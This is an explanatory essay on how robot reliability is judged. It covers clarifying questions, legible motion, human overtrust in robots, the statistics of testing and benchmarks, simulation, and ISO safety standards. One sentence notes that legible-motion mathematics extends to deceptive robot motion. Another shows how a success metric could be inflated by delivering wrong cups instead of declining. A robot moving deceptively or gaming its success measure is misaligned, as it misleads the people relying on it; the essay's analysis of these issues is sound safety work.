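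Whether a robot should ask a clarifying question depends on how likely it is to make a mistake and how serious the mistake would be. Suppose it takes 4 seconds to ask and get an answer, and 20 seconds to exchange a wrong cup. If the robot is 48% likely to be right about cup A, guessing wastes an average of 0.52 × 20 = 10.4 seconds, so it should ask. If it is 90% likely to be right, guessing wastes an average of 2 seconds, so it should hand over the cup. But if the other cup holds scalding tea, a mistake could burn someone, so the robot should ask even when it is 90% likely to be right.

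KnowNo, by contrast, treats a wrong cup and a burn as the same kind of error, although Ivanova and colleagues mention a later method that takes risk into account. But weighing consequences requires accurate probabilities, and conformal prediction was meant to work without them. A designer could combine the two approaches by calibrating a stricter threshold for hot drinks and knives.

The timing of a question can also matter more than the few seconds it takes to answer. A robot should ask where to put a hot pan before picking it up or, if it is already holding the pan, put it down somewhere safe before asking. Yuan and colleagues counted each question as a single step of human effort, which is reasonable for someone standing beside a laboratory robot but less so for a nurse who is busy with another patient.

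The guarantee also depends on the answers. Ren and colleagues assume that the person answers faithfully and list this as a limitation. If the conformal method leaves out the right reading with probability ε, the robot asks a share *h* of the time, and people answer wrongly in a share *a* of those cases, then

P(wrong reading) ≤ ε + *h* × *a*.

With ε = 0.15, *h* = 0.67 and *a* = 0.05, the bound is about 0.18, so the guaranteed rate of right readings falls from 85% to about 82%.

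For some users, *a* could be much higher. A person with dementia may forget the question. Someone recovering from a stroke may know which cup she wants but be unable to find the word, so the robot could hold up each cup in turn and let her nod. Other users may have no answer because they have never thought about the question.

If nobody answers its question, the robot needs a safe default. KnowNo stops the task if the right option is not among those it offers, but stopping leaves a thirsty person without a drink. At the kitchen table, the robot could put both cups within her reach. That would not be safe when a patient asks for "my pills" and there are two bottles, so the robot should leave both where they are and call someone who knows which one he takes.

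## Whether predictable behaviour leads people to rely on a robot correctly

A robot that asks which cup a person wants gives her a chance to correct it before it acts. She can also have that chance if she can tell from the robot's movements what it is about to do. Many researchers therefore want robots to be predictable, but they use "predictable" in two senses.

Engineers call a robot predictable when a verified model sets limits on what it can do, while bystanders use the word for a robot that does what they expect. A robot arm proven to stay below 0.25 m/s may still startle a bystander by swinging round the back of the kettle to reach a cup. She may also stop watching a robot that has no proven limits because it reaches for cups in the same way every morning.

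### Predictable and legible motion

A bystander's expectations depend on what she already knows. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, call motion *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect, and *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the goal can work it out quickly and confidently. Handwriting can be predictable without being legible, since people expect a diary to be in its owner's everyday scrawl, which can be hard to read.

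The two properties can conflict when several goals are close together. If two cups stand side by side, people expect the robot to reach straight for one, but for much of the way that movement looks like a reach for the other. If the robot first swings its hand out to the right, people can tell sooner that it is reaching for the right-hand cup, but few would have expected the detour.

The 2013 paper mainly found that making a robot's intent clearer can make its movement less expected. Kwok and colleagues obscure this by citing the paper as evidence that motion which communicates intent improves predictability.

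### Inferring the goal from part of a movement

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give the mathematics in full. Suppose the robot's hand started at S and has reached Q. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an observer assigns to a goal G is

P(G | S→Q) ∝ P(S→Q | G) × P(G),

where P(G) is how likely she thought the goal was before the hand moved. To calculate P(S→Q | G), the model assumes that she expects efficient movements. Each path has a cost C, such as its length, and its probability falls exponentially as the cost rises. P(S→Q | G) is then the share of all the probability on paths from S to G that belongs to paths beginning with the part she has seen.

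Adding up every possible path is difficult, so a simple approximation uses only the cheapest one. If V_G(X) is the cost of the cheapest path from a point X to the goal, then

P(S→Q | G) ≈ exp(−[C(S→Q) + V_G(Q) − V_G(S)]).

When cost means length, the expression in square brackets is the detour the hand has made if it is really going to G.

In an invented example, two cups stand 60 cm in front of the robot's hand, one 8 cm to the left and one 8 cm to the right. The robot's target is the cup on the right. Every 5 cm of path adds a penalty of one unit, and the observer initially thinks each cup is equally likely to be the target. The table shows what she would infer when the hand is halfway forward.

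| Path | Detour if the goal is the right cup | Detour if the goal is the left cup | Probability of the right cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the right cup | 0 cm | 2.0 cm | 0.60 |
| Through a point 12.5 cm to the right | 2.3 cm | 8.3 cm | 0.77 |

For the second path, the calculation is

exp(−2.3/5) / [exp(−2.3/5) + exp(−8.3/5)] ≈ 0.77.

The robot's hand travels only 2.3 cm farther, about 4% of the direct distance, and the observer is noticeably surer of its goal. The detour helps less if she has just asked for the right cup and already gives it a probability of 0.9. Her estimate then rises to 0.93 with the straight path and 0.97 with the longer one.

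### How well the model describes real observers

Dragan and Srinivasa describe an experiment with 432 people, recruited online, who watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects. To measure predictability, the researchers asked some people to imagine and draw the movement they expected, then rate on a seven-point scale how well the video matched it. To measure legibility, they asked others to stop the video as soon as they knew the goal.

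The results supported the model only weakly. People rated the straight movement 0.8 points closer to what they had expected. They did better with the exaggerated movement on a score that combined speed and correctness, at 6.75 compared with 5.73. Random guessing would have scored 2.5. Both differences were statistically significant, but the type of movement explained only about 2% of the variation in each.

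HERB was an exception, since people did not find its straight reach more predictable. The researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to move and got five different answers. One thought its large hand would have to avoid the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. The researchers count the human figure as support for the model, but the printed p-value for that comparison is 0.28, so either the value is a misprint or the result is not significant.

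A robot can also exaggerate its movements too much. In a second experiment with 297 people, legibility improved as the dot's path became more exaggerated, then levelled off. Another 90 people saw the first half of a path. When the exaggeration was most extreme, they were less confident about the goal than when it was moderate, and more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither object.

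An engineer could make legibility a requirement, for example that an observer should give the correct cup a probability of at least 0.75 by the halfway point. In the invented example, the straight path would fail and the longer one would pass. A program could check this, but the result would mean little if the person at the table expected something other than the shortest path, as several people did with HERB.

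Legible motion shows a person sooner which cup the robot has chosen, so that she can object, but it does not make the robot choose the right one. It is useful only if the movement reflects the robot's actual goal, and *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extends the same mathematics to deceptive motion.

### Nonverbal cues in teamwork

In *Effects of Nonverbal Communication on Efficiency and Robustness in Human-Robot Teamwork*, Breazeal, Kidd and colleagues (2005) tested whether nonverbal cues help people finish a job. They asked 21 volunteers to teach Leonardo, a humanoid robot that doesn't speak, the names of three coloured buttons and then have it switch them all on. No hidden operator controlled Leonardo, and it sometimes missed a pointing gesture or misheard a sentence.

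With one group, Leonardo looked at whatever the person pointed to and shrugged when it did not understand. With the other group, it looked straight ahead and glanced at a button only right before pressing or pointing to it. It nodded or shook its head only to answer a direct question. The table shows the average time people needed, by number of errors.

| Errors during the task | With gaze and shrugs | Without them |
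|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 64 s | 82 s |
| 2 to 4 | 119 s | 184 s |
| More than 4 | 118 s | 401 s |
| All sessions | 101 s | 175 s |

The cues seem to have helped most when there was a misunderstanding. If a person pointed to the blue button and Leonardo kept looking at the red one, she saw the mistake at once and could point again or teach it the name of the red button instead. Without the cues, she might discover the mistake only when Leonardo later pressed the wrong button, and then have to work out its cause.

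The evidence is thin, however. Breazeal and colleagues analysed video of only nine people in each group, so some rows of the table may describe very few people. They also reported no significance test for the times. People who saw the cues found Leonardo easier to understand but did not rate the interaction as more effective. In *Robot nonverbal behavior improves task performance in difficult collaborations* (2016), Admoni, Weng and colleagues also found that a robot's nonverbal behaviour helped when the task was hard but made little difference when it was easy.

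A misleading cue can be worse than no cue. In one session, Leonardo nodded by accident after a person named a button. She took the nod as confirmation that the robot had learned the name, and needed longer than usual to realise that it had not. A designer should make the kitchen robot nod only after it has recorded what the person wants.

### Following a faulty robot in an emergency

A robot's gaze and gestures help a person judge what it is doing at that moment, but she also has to decide how far to rely on it when she isn't watching. Her trust is *calibrated* if it matches how well the robot performs, and it is most useful if she can tell when the robot is likely to be wrong. Suppose the robot brings the wrong cup in 10 of 100 requests, and she has time to check only 10 cups before drinking. She catches every mistake if she checks the ten wrong cups, but only one on average if she picks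 ten at random.

In one experiment, people relied on a robot whether or not it had performed well. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes how a robot guided each of 26 participants to a room, performing badly on the way for half of them. When the researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm, all 26 followed the robot's directions.

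Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment in which a hidden researcher controlled a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. When the robot performed badly, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one. After the alarm, it pointed towards an exit at the back of the building, although participants had come in through a doorway marked with exit signs.

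Forty-two people took part, including those in smaller follow-up tests. In some of these tests, an experimenter told people that the robot had broken down, and they followed it anyway. Only obvious errors during the emergency itself made people question its directions. Even when the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people did not leave the way they had come in.

Few participants saw the robot fail beforehand. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow such a robot, a group of 13 would contain no refusals about 5% of the time. Following the robot to the back exit also wasn't clearly foolish, since a guide robot might have had information about where the fire was. The dark room is better evidence of overtrust. Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, thought people believe robots "know more about the world than they really do". The team also suggested that the robot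 became an authority figure under time pressure.

In simulations without a realistic emergency, by contrast, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016) report that people in their earlier experiments trusted robots much less after a single mistake. They then tested ways for a robot to regain trust in a simulated office evacuation with 319 participants. An apology, a promise to do better or an extra reason to trust the robot could each work when offered the next time the robot asked for people's trust, but not straight after the mistake.

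The two sets of results may differ because people using a computer simulation have time to think and no reason to be afraid. Both results should concern designers, because people in the physical building still trusted the robot after seeing evidence that it performed poorly, and in the simulation a well-timed apology could restore trust in a robot that had not improved.

Researchers have continued to run such tests on people who do not expect an alarm. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) studied 112 participants, alone and in groups, with a robot that offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. Wagner, who was also on that team, still concluded that people tend to overtrust robots in the announcement of a 2024 talk, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*.

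### Complying with a faulty robot at home

*Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) reports results that time pressure cannot explain. The experiment took place in the Robot House, as did the Care-O-bot study. Forty people were invited, one at a time, to have lunch with a friend who was not yet home when they arrived, so the friend's robot received them. The robot worked correctly for some visitors, but for the others it carried out the wrong choice when they gave it an instruction, and sometimes drove in the wrong direction.

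The robot then asked the visitor to do four odd things: throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, look up a recipe on the friend's laptop, and log in with a password the robot supplied.

Visitors who met the faulty robot rated it as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they were about as willing to do what it asked as visitors who met the working one. Compliance depended on the request, for instance on whether its effects could be undone. The University of Hertfordshire's press release *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future* states that 89.4% of participants followed the instructions. No whole number of the 40 participants gives that percentage, but 143 of the 160 requests does.

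The researchers sorted the visitors' explanations in a companion paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015). Twenty-six of the 40 described something like an "autopilot mode", in which they followed instructions without questioning them. Eight mentioned that they were in an experiment, and six expressed regret. Some regarded the robot as an extension of the researchers, and a few brought up Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience to authority.

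These answers weaken the study as evidence about private homes. Someone who pours juice into a plant because a university seems to want it may not have misjudged the robot. The researchers acknowledge this problem but say it is hard to avoid. An ethics board is unlikely to approve a test with real danger, and participants in an approved study may feel safe whatever the robot does.

People's actions suggest that noticing a robot's faults is not enough to make them refuse a bad request. A maker who relied on questionnaires would miss this, and would conclude from people's ratings that they had noticed the faults and adjusted their trust.

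### How people change as they get used to a robot

All these encounters were short, but a household may keep a robot for years. *A matter of consequences* combined a storyboard study of 154 people with a smaller study in which 6 people met a physical robot repeatedly over three weeks. Errors damaged trust more when they had severe consequences and when they came at the beginning. If this holds over longer periods, people may trust a robot too much when its camera slowly deteriorates after a good first month.

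People also become less careful around a machine that has not failed, as Kress-Gazit and colleagues warn, and this can cancel out an improvement in the robot. Suppose the kitchen robot fumbles 1 handover in 100 during its first week, and the person saves 9 out of 10 of those cups because she keeps her free hand underneath. The chance that a cup falls is

0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001.

By the third month, an update has halved the fumbles, but she has stopped holding her hand there and saves only 2 in 10. The chance is now

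0.005 × 0.8 = 0.004.

The robot has become twice as reliable, but cups fall four times as often, and a test of the robot alone would show only the improvement.

The robot may also receive less information over time. Kress-Gazit and colleagues point out that people may show less emotion once the novelty wears off, and give less control input as they come to trust the robot. A robot that learned to recognise puzzled faces in its first week may see fewer of them in the third month, even if it makes the same mistakes.

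The robot and the person can also change each other's behaviour. If the robot slows down whenever a hand comes close, an impatient person may learn to reach in and take the cup early. The robot then slows down more often, and the person reaches in even sooner. Kress-Gazit and colleagues want engineers to study what behaviour such feedback loops produce and verify that it is safe. They also call for monitors that detect, while the robot is running, how a person has adapted.

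Changes like these can invalidate a proof that assumes the person keeps hold of the cup. A hard limit on the gripper's force doesn't depend on her holding the cup, so it still applies when she stops paying attention.

### Whether satisfied users are evidence of reliability

Kwok and colleagues judge reliability by people's goals and expectations. The evidence on trust gives reason to doubt expectations as a measure, but not goals. A robot that brings a patient the wrong medicine has failed to meet his goal, even if he expected that medicine and thanks the robot. A patient who trusts the robot too much may not look for the mistakes that would change his mind, so his expectations are poor evidence of reliability. The complaints of someone who trusts it too little are also poor evidence.

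Their account of common ground also depends on partners objecting when they seem to misunderstand each other, but most visitors to the Robot House did not object even when the robot asked them to throw away a friend's post. This result may not apply to every exchange, because those visitors were carrying out the robot's requests rather than making their own. Someone who asks for the blue cup and sees the robot reach for the white one knows what she wanted, as Leonardo's teachers did, so she has little reason to defer to the robot. The risk that she will not object is greater when the robot has information she lacks, such as which exit is clear or whether a dose is due.

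Defenders of a bounded claim can respond by including people's reliance in the claim. A maker could count both the wrong cups and how many of them the person noticed before drinking, then repeat the measurement after three months. This requires the robot to make mistakes, so testers could, with the household's consent, have it occasionally offer a wrong but harmless cup. That would show whether people still check their cups. However, people who expect planted mistakes may check more carefully than usual, and someone who always checks a cup may still swallow a pill without looking.

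## How much testing would show that a robot is reliable

People who no longer check what a robot brings them depend on the tests its maker ran, and those tests are often short. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Binary Success* that evaluators of robot arms often run only 10 to 60 trials, because trials on real hardware are slow and expensive. Even 60 successes out of 60 would be consistent with a failure rate of almost 5%.

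### What a run without failures shows

Suppose the kitchen robot fails a share *p* of requests, and the requests are independent of one another. The probability of *n* successes in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers usually want 95% confidence, so they look for the failure rate at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

Any higher failure rate would make the run even less likely. The table shows how many successes in a row it takes to support a reliability claim, and how long one robot would need to achieve them at 20 requests a day.

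| Success rate claimed | Trials without a failure | Time at 20 requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 299 | 15 days |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 5 months |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 4 years |
| 99.999% | 299,572 | 41 years |

Engineers call the reliability level in the last row "five nines", and Corsi and colleagues consider the testing needed to show it infeasible. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, went further at a conference in June 2026, calling it a "big misunderstanding that testing gets you safety" (quoted in James, 2026, *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety*).

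A robot has to be much more reliable than the claim to be likely to pass such a test. One that succeeds 99.5% of the time would get through 299 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. Testers can allow for some failures by planning a longer test. 473 trials with at most one failure also support a claim of 99% reliability, as do 628 with at most two. But testers have to choose the number of trials and allowed failures before they start. If they plan 299 trials, see one failure and then extend the test to 473, the robot gets a second chance, and one with a 1% failure rate would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

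Software updates require more testing, because results for one version may not hold for the next. If the maker updates the software every month, one test robot completes about 600 requests on each version, enough to support a claim of 99.5% reliability. A hundred test robots could support a claim of 99.995%.

Corsi and colleagues tested a physical robot with a safety shield, and it completed 18 runs without a collision. By the exact formula, its true collision rate could still be as high as 15.3%. The comparison with the unshielded robot, which collided in 5 of 18 runs, is more informative. If the shield made no difference, there would be only about a 2% chance that all five collisions would occur in the unshielded runs, so the 36 runs are fairly good evidence that the shield helps.

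All these figures assume independent trials in conditions like those of real use. A tester who repeats the same request 299 times at one table learns very little about how the robot would perform in other kitchens. To claim that the robot works in 95% of homes, the maker would need to test it in 59 customers' homes, chosen at random, and find that it works in every one. It matters just as much that the participants resemble the people who will use the robot. Most of the BERT 2 volunteers knew robotics, so even a perfect score would have been weak evidence that the robot would work reliably with hospital patients.

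### Tasks with many steps

A robot that completes each step of a task 99% of the time can still fail often at the whole task. If making tea takes 20 independent steps, the robot completes all of them only about 82% of the time. Similarly, a robot with a 1% chance of dropping a cup on each request has about an 82% chance of getting through a day of 20 requests without dropping one.

For the whole task to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.95% of the time. Showing this for a single step would take about 6,000 trials without a failure.

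Steps are rarely independent, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that an early mistake may show up only after the robot has few ways left to recover. A robot can do much better if it notices its mistakes in time. If it always notices a failed step and can retry it once with the same 99% chance of success, it completes the task 99.8% of the time. If it notices only half of its failures, it completes the task 90% of the time. Unlike multiplying the results for single steps, testing the whole task captures these effects.

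### Comparing two versions with fewer trials

Often a maker only wants to know whether a new version is better than the old one. If the two versions succeed with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, a conventional test needs roughly

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

trials of each version. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of reporting one that does not exist. To tell 56% from 92%, about 19 trials of each version are enough. Telling 68% from 76% takes about 490.

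The tester doesn't know the two rates beforehand, so she can't tell which of these tests she needs. If she uses a conventional test but checks the results after every trial and stops as soon as the difference looks convincing, she raises the risk of a false result. A *sequential test* lets her check after every trial while keeping that risk within the chosen limit.

Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed a sequential test called STEP for results that are either a success or a failure. The tester first sets the largest number of trials she is willing to run. A program then works out whether she should stop or continue for every possible tally of successes at every point in the test. It marks as many tallies as it can for stopping while keeping the total risk of a false result within the limit. In simulated comparisons, STEP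 needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests. The table shows its results on real robots.

| Comparison | Success rates | Trials run of each | Trials STEP needed of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, after less or more training | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 to 23 |
| Cleaning up a spill, with a new or a familiar towel and mug | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 to 13 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, in two settings with different amounts of clutter | 59% and 68% | 100 | Undecided |
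| Putting a carrot on a plate, with two different models | 68% and 76% | 100 | Undecided |

The range in the first two rows depends on the maximum number of trials the testers set, from 50 to 500. In the last two rows, a researcher who compared only the percentages would have announced a winner that the data do not support. The towel result is also limited because the 50 trials used only five starting positions, ten times each.

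N-SCORE, which Snyder and colleagues introduced in 2026, also accepts partial credit. It keeps a running score that starts at 1. After one trial of each version, the tester multiplies the score by

1 + ξ(*r*_new − *r*_old),

where each *r* is the credit that version earned, from 0 to 1, and ξ is a weight between 0 and 1 set before the trial. She concludes that the new version is better when the score reaches 1/0.05 = 20. With ξ fixed at 0.5 and no partial credit, the score grows by half whenever only the new version succeeds and halves whenever only the old one does. Eight wins for the new version and no losses would be enough, since 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6. After one loss, it would need ten wins.

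If the new version is no better, the score, which is a running product, does not grow on average and has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore look at it as often as she likes.

Snyder and colleagues applied several sequential tests to existing results from real robots, with 50 trials per version and task. The tests would have needed 16% to 25% fewer trials if they counted only successes and failures. With partial credit for completed parts of the task, they would have needed about 45% fewer, and about 70% fewer on results from a simulator. Partial credit helps because a pass-or-fail test gives the same score of zero to a robot that sets most of the table and one that never moves.

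### What recent robots achieve

In *RoboArena*, one of the largest independent tests of learned robots, evaluators at seven universities compared seven general-purpose *policies*, the trained models that choose a robot's actions (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025). They all used the same type of robot arm but chose their own tasks and surroundings. In each session, an evaluator ran two policies one after the other without knowing which was which, scored each one's progress from 0 to 100, and recorded which they preferred.

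*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores for these policies. The best, π0-FAST, made 46% of full progress. Four others scored between 40% and 43%, π0 scored 35%, and the last scored 5%. Evaluators could choose tasks they expected to be difficult, so these scores don't show how often the policies would fail at everyday chores. Newer policies may also do better.

Even 5,106 runs did not settle the order of seven policies. If a tester accepted a 5% risk of error in each of the 21 pairs and the errors were independent, she would have a 66% chance of making at least one error. Badithela and colleagues limited the risk of any error in the whole ranking to 10%, and could conclude only that the top five policies were better than π0 and that π0 was better than the last. RoboArena's own leaderboard method produced a complete ranking, but it changed the order of some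 of the top five as more data arrived. AnyRank concentrates trials on the pairs most likely to yield a decision, so it needs up to half as many real trials as simpler methods with the same error limit.

The company that runs the Physical AI Leaderboard (PhAIL) measures how fast robots work and how often they need help. Its launch post, *introducing phail*, describes hundreds of runs for each of four vision-language-action models. In each run, a robot moved items from one container to another, and the operator did not know which model was running. According to *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026), slides from April, the best model reached 5% of human throughput and needed a person's help about every 4 minutes. The company was testing other developers' models, so it had less reason than those developers to overstate their performance, but the headline figures come without error margins.

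If requests for help come at a constant average rate, the probability of working for *t* minutes without one is

R(*t*) = e^(−*t*/4).

For ten minutes this is about 0.08. A robot would need to average about 9.5 hours between interventions to have a 90% chance of working for an hour without one.

Developers also report figures for their own systems. *ARMADA* (2025) reports that its system's share of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points after two rounds of further training, compared with 8.8 points for an older system. ARMADA started with more interventions, so it had more room to improve. These figures show progress within a laboratory, but a buyer cannot tell from them how long the robot would work unaided in her kitchen.

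An intervention also needs a definition. *Habilis-β* (2026) describes one-hour runs in which testers count an intervention if the robot exceeds a time limit or the operator stops it. A longer time limit would make the same robot look more reliable. If a robot runs for one hour without an intervention, testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that its average time between interventions is at least 20 minutes.

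Without a fixed rule for when to step in, the number of interventions also depends on the supervisor. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot as it learned three tasks, and they tended to step in when its progress stalled. Only 52% to 70% of their corrections were better than what the robot was about to do. An impatient supervisor could therefore lower a robot's score by interrupting movements that were going well.

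### How far scores fall when conditions change

Scores can fall sharply when testers make changes that a person would hardly notice. In the spill-cleaning test, the policy's success rate fell from 80% with the familiar white towel and short blue mug to 28% with a checked towel and a tall cyan mug. A maker who tested only the familiar pair could have honestly reported 80%, but a buyer with different mugs would have got a robot that failed much more often.

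The PhAIL slides report that one model, GR00T, lost 22 percentage points when something blocked the camera. In the carrot test, by contrast, 100 trials in each of two settings were too few to show whether more frequent clutter made a difference.

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* found that some VLAs partly ignore their instructions. If a robot's score stays the same after a tester rephrases a request, the robot may just not be using the words. The tester should also change what the request means, for example from the blue cup to the white one, and check that the robot's behaviour changes to match.

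### One log and three reliabilities

Even with a large, representative set of trials, someone has to decide which ones count as failures. Suppose the kitchen robot receives 20 requests for a cup in one day, and three people review the log. The maker counts a request as a success if the robot delivered any cup, a safety inspector if the robot kept to its speed limit near people and dropped nothing, and the user if she was satisfied.

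| Requests | What happened | Maker | Inspector | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The robot gently delivered the right cup | Success | Success | Success |
| 3 | It delivered the right cup but moved too fast, and she did not notice | Success | Failure | Success |
| 2 | It gently delivered the wrong cup | Success | Success | Failure |
| 2 | It could not see because of glare and declined | Failure | Success | Failure |
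| 1 | It delivered the right cup after so many questions that she was annoyed | Success | Success | Failure |
| **20** | **Success rate** | **90%** | **85%** | **75%** |

All three have counted correctly. Only 12 requests, or 60%, satisfied everyone, a figure that does not appear in any single column. More days of the same kind would narrow the error margins around the three percentages but would not bring the percentages closer together.

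The choice of rule also affects how engineers change the robot. If the robot delivered a cup in the two cases of glare instead of declining, the maker's figure would rise to 100%, even if both cups were wrong.

Real tests show the same effect. The robot that Corsi and colleagues tested reached its goal equally often with and without its shield, so a test can distinguish the two versions only if it counts collisions as failures.

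A disagreement about RoboArena's ranking may have a similar cause. On a smaller set of four policies, the leaderboard method ranked PG-Diff above π0-FAST based on which one evaluators preferred. Badithela and colleagues count this as a probable error because π0-FAST made more progress on average. But Atreya and colleagues let evaluators decide what made one policy better. An evaluator might reasonably prefer a robot that gets slightly less done but moves more smoothly, so both rankings could be right, one about evaluators' preferences and the other about average progress.

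### What simulation can add

Engineers can run many more trials in simulation. At 30 seconds each, 300,000 handovers would take one real robot 104 days of nonstop work, but 100 simulators running at real-time speed could finish them in about a day. Engineers can also simulate events that would be dangerous to stage, such as a child reaching for a knife. In *We know how to build smarter robots*, Kolhar (2026) argues that no list of test cases can cover everything that the most autonomous robots, which learn by trial and error, might do. Kolhar, a test engineer at the humanoid robot company Figure AI writing in a personal capacity, recommends combining large-scale simulation with formal guarantees.

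Simulating 300,000 successes supports a claim of 99.999% reliability only for the simulated robot. NVIDIA, which develops simulation software, warns on its developer blog that if engineers train and test a model in the same simulated environment, a high score may show only that the model has memorised that environment.

How well simulated results predict real ones varies widely. Badithela and colleagues used a *video world model*, a network that generates video of what would happen after each action, to estimate how well policies would perform. For the top six RoboArena policies, the correlation between the model's estimates and the real results was 0.05, almost useless for ranking them. For folding a towel, the correlation was 0.89 after they trained the model on recordings of a robot playing with objects. Even then, the predictions only reduced the number of real trials their method needed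 from 204 to 195.

Simulated trials can still make a reliability estimate more precise if engineers check them against real ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) addresses how to combine a few real trials with many simulated ones and get a valid error margin. One approach is to recreate each real trial in the simulator and measure how much the two results differ.

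Suppose the kitchen robot succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated trials. Engineers then test it in 50 more scenes, each run both in the simulator and in reality. It succeeds in 45 of the simulated runs and 40 of the real ones, and the results differ in only five scenes. The simulator overestimates the success rate by 10 points in these scenes, so the engineers lower their estimate from 90% to 80%. The 50 real trials alone would give the same estimate, with a margin of about plus or minus 11 points. Adding the simulated trials shrinks the margin to about 8.5 points, the same as 85 real trials would give. If the simulator's average had been the same but its failures were unrelated to the real ones, this correction would have widened the margin to about 14 points.

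Simulating people adds a problem that more accurate physics cannot fix. The program counts a simulated person as satisfied whenever its conditions are met, whether or not a real user would be.

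## Which meaning of reliability standards and law use

Testers can choose what to count as a failure, but standards committees and legislators have already decided this for some failures, mostly those that cause injury. Their rules draw on all three views of reliability, and under most of these rules, bringing someone the wrong cup doesn't count as a failure.

### Dangerous failures per hour

*Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly. A *safety function* reduces a risk, for example by stopping the kitchen robot's arm if its hand moves too fast near a person. ISO 13849-1, a standard for machine control systems, grades safety functions into *performance levels* by how often they may fail dangerously, meaning that the protection would not work if someone needed it. ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, relies on these levels.

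The table's last column applies the limits to one safety function in a hypothetical fleet of 10,000 robots, each running 2,000 hours a year.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failures per year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 200 to 2,000 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 60 to 200 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 20 to 60 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 to 20 |
| e | Below 10⁻⁷ | Fewer than 2 |

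At the upper limit of level d, the calculation is

10,000 × 2,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 20.

Each of these 20 failures leads to an injury only if the hand also moves too fast while the protection is missing and a person is in its way.

Engineers calculate such a low rate from component data, taking into account any backup channels and how many faults the system detects by itself. They can't establish it by watching robots, because showing with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than one in a million hours would take about 3 million hours without a failure, or 342 years for one robot running day and night.

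The level a safety function needs depends on how serious the injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could avoid it. If the injury could be serious and people are often exposed, ISO 13849-1 recommends level d when they can get out of the way and level e when they can't. A judgement about whether a frail user could pull her hand back in time can therefore change the permitted failure rate tenfold.

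Companies sometimes describe these ratings as reliability. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that an independent body had certified its robot arm, whose 47 safety functions all meet level d, "signifying a high level of reliability". But the rating applies to each function, not to the robot as a whole. If each function failed at the highest rate level d allows, the invented fleet would have 47 × 20 = 940 dangerous failures a year. That figure is too pessimistic, because functions that share parts would often fail together and a good design stays well below the limit.

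The rating also does not measure how well the robot does its job. If each robot in the fleet receives 20 requests for a cup on 250 days a year and brings the wrong one 1% of the time, the fleet brings the wrong cup 500,000 times a year, and none of these errors is a dangerous failure. The rating measures conformity to a very narrow specification that covers only the protective functions.

### Machine learning in safety functions

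The hourly rates describe hardware that breaks at random. A programming mistake produces the same wrong result whenever the same conditions arise, so ISO 13849-1 gives no hourly rate for it and instead sets rules for how engineers specify, write and test the software. These rules are hard to apply to a neural network that detects people, because nobody wrote its behaviour down.

ISO and the IEC addressed this problem in a 2024 technical report, TR 5469, and in the TS 22440 series that builds on it, which has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. The report distinguishes AI that carries out a safety function from AI that can only affect safety indirectly. A vision-language-action model that moves the arm while a conventional monitor limits the arm's speed belongs in the second group, and its maker has to prove much less about it. FEARL similarly pairs a large unverified model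 with a small verified network. But if the robot relies on a learned camera system to detect people, that system is part of the safety function, and the maker has to justify trusting it.

### Robots that fall when they lose power

Many machines become safe when someone cuts the power. A robot arm bolted to a table stops, and its brakes hold it in place. A two-legged humanoid needs power to stay upright, so an emergency stop that cuts its power can make it fall on someone nearby.

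The fall itself can be dangerous. If a robot 1.7 m tall topples like a rigid rod with its feet in place, its head reaches the floor at

√(3 × 9.81 × 1.7) ≈ 7.1 m/s,

about 28 times the limit of 0.25 m/s used for the kitchen robot's hand. A designer can have the robot kneel or sit before its power goes off, but this takes time and requires a working controller. A loss of power, normally a safe failure in a bolted arm, becomes a dangerous one, and the battery and the balancing software become part of the protection.

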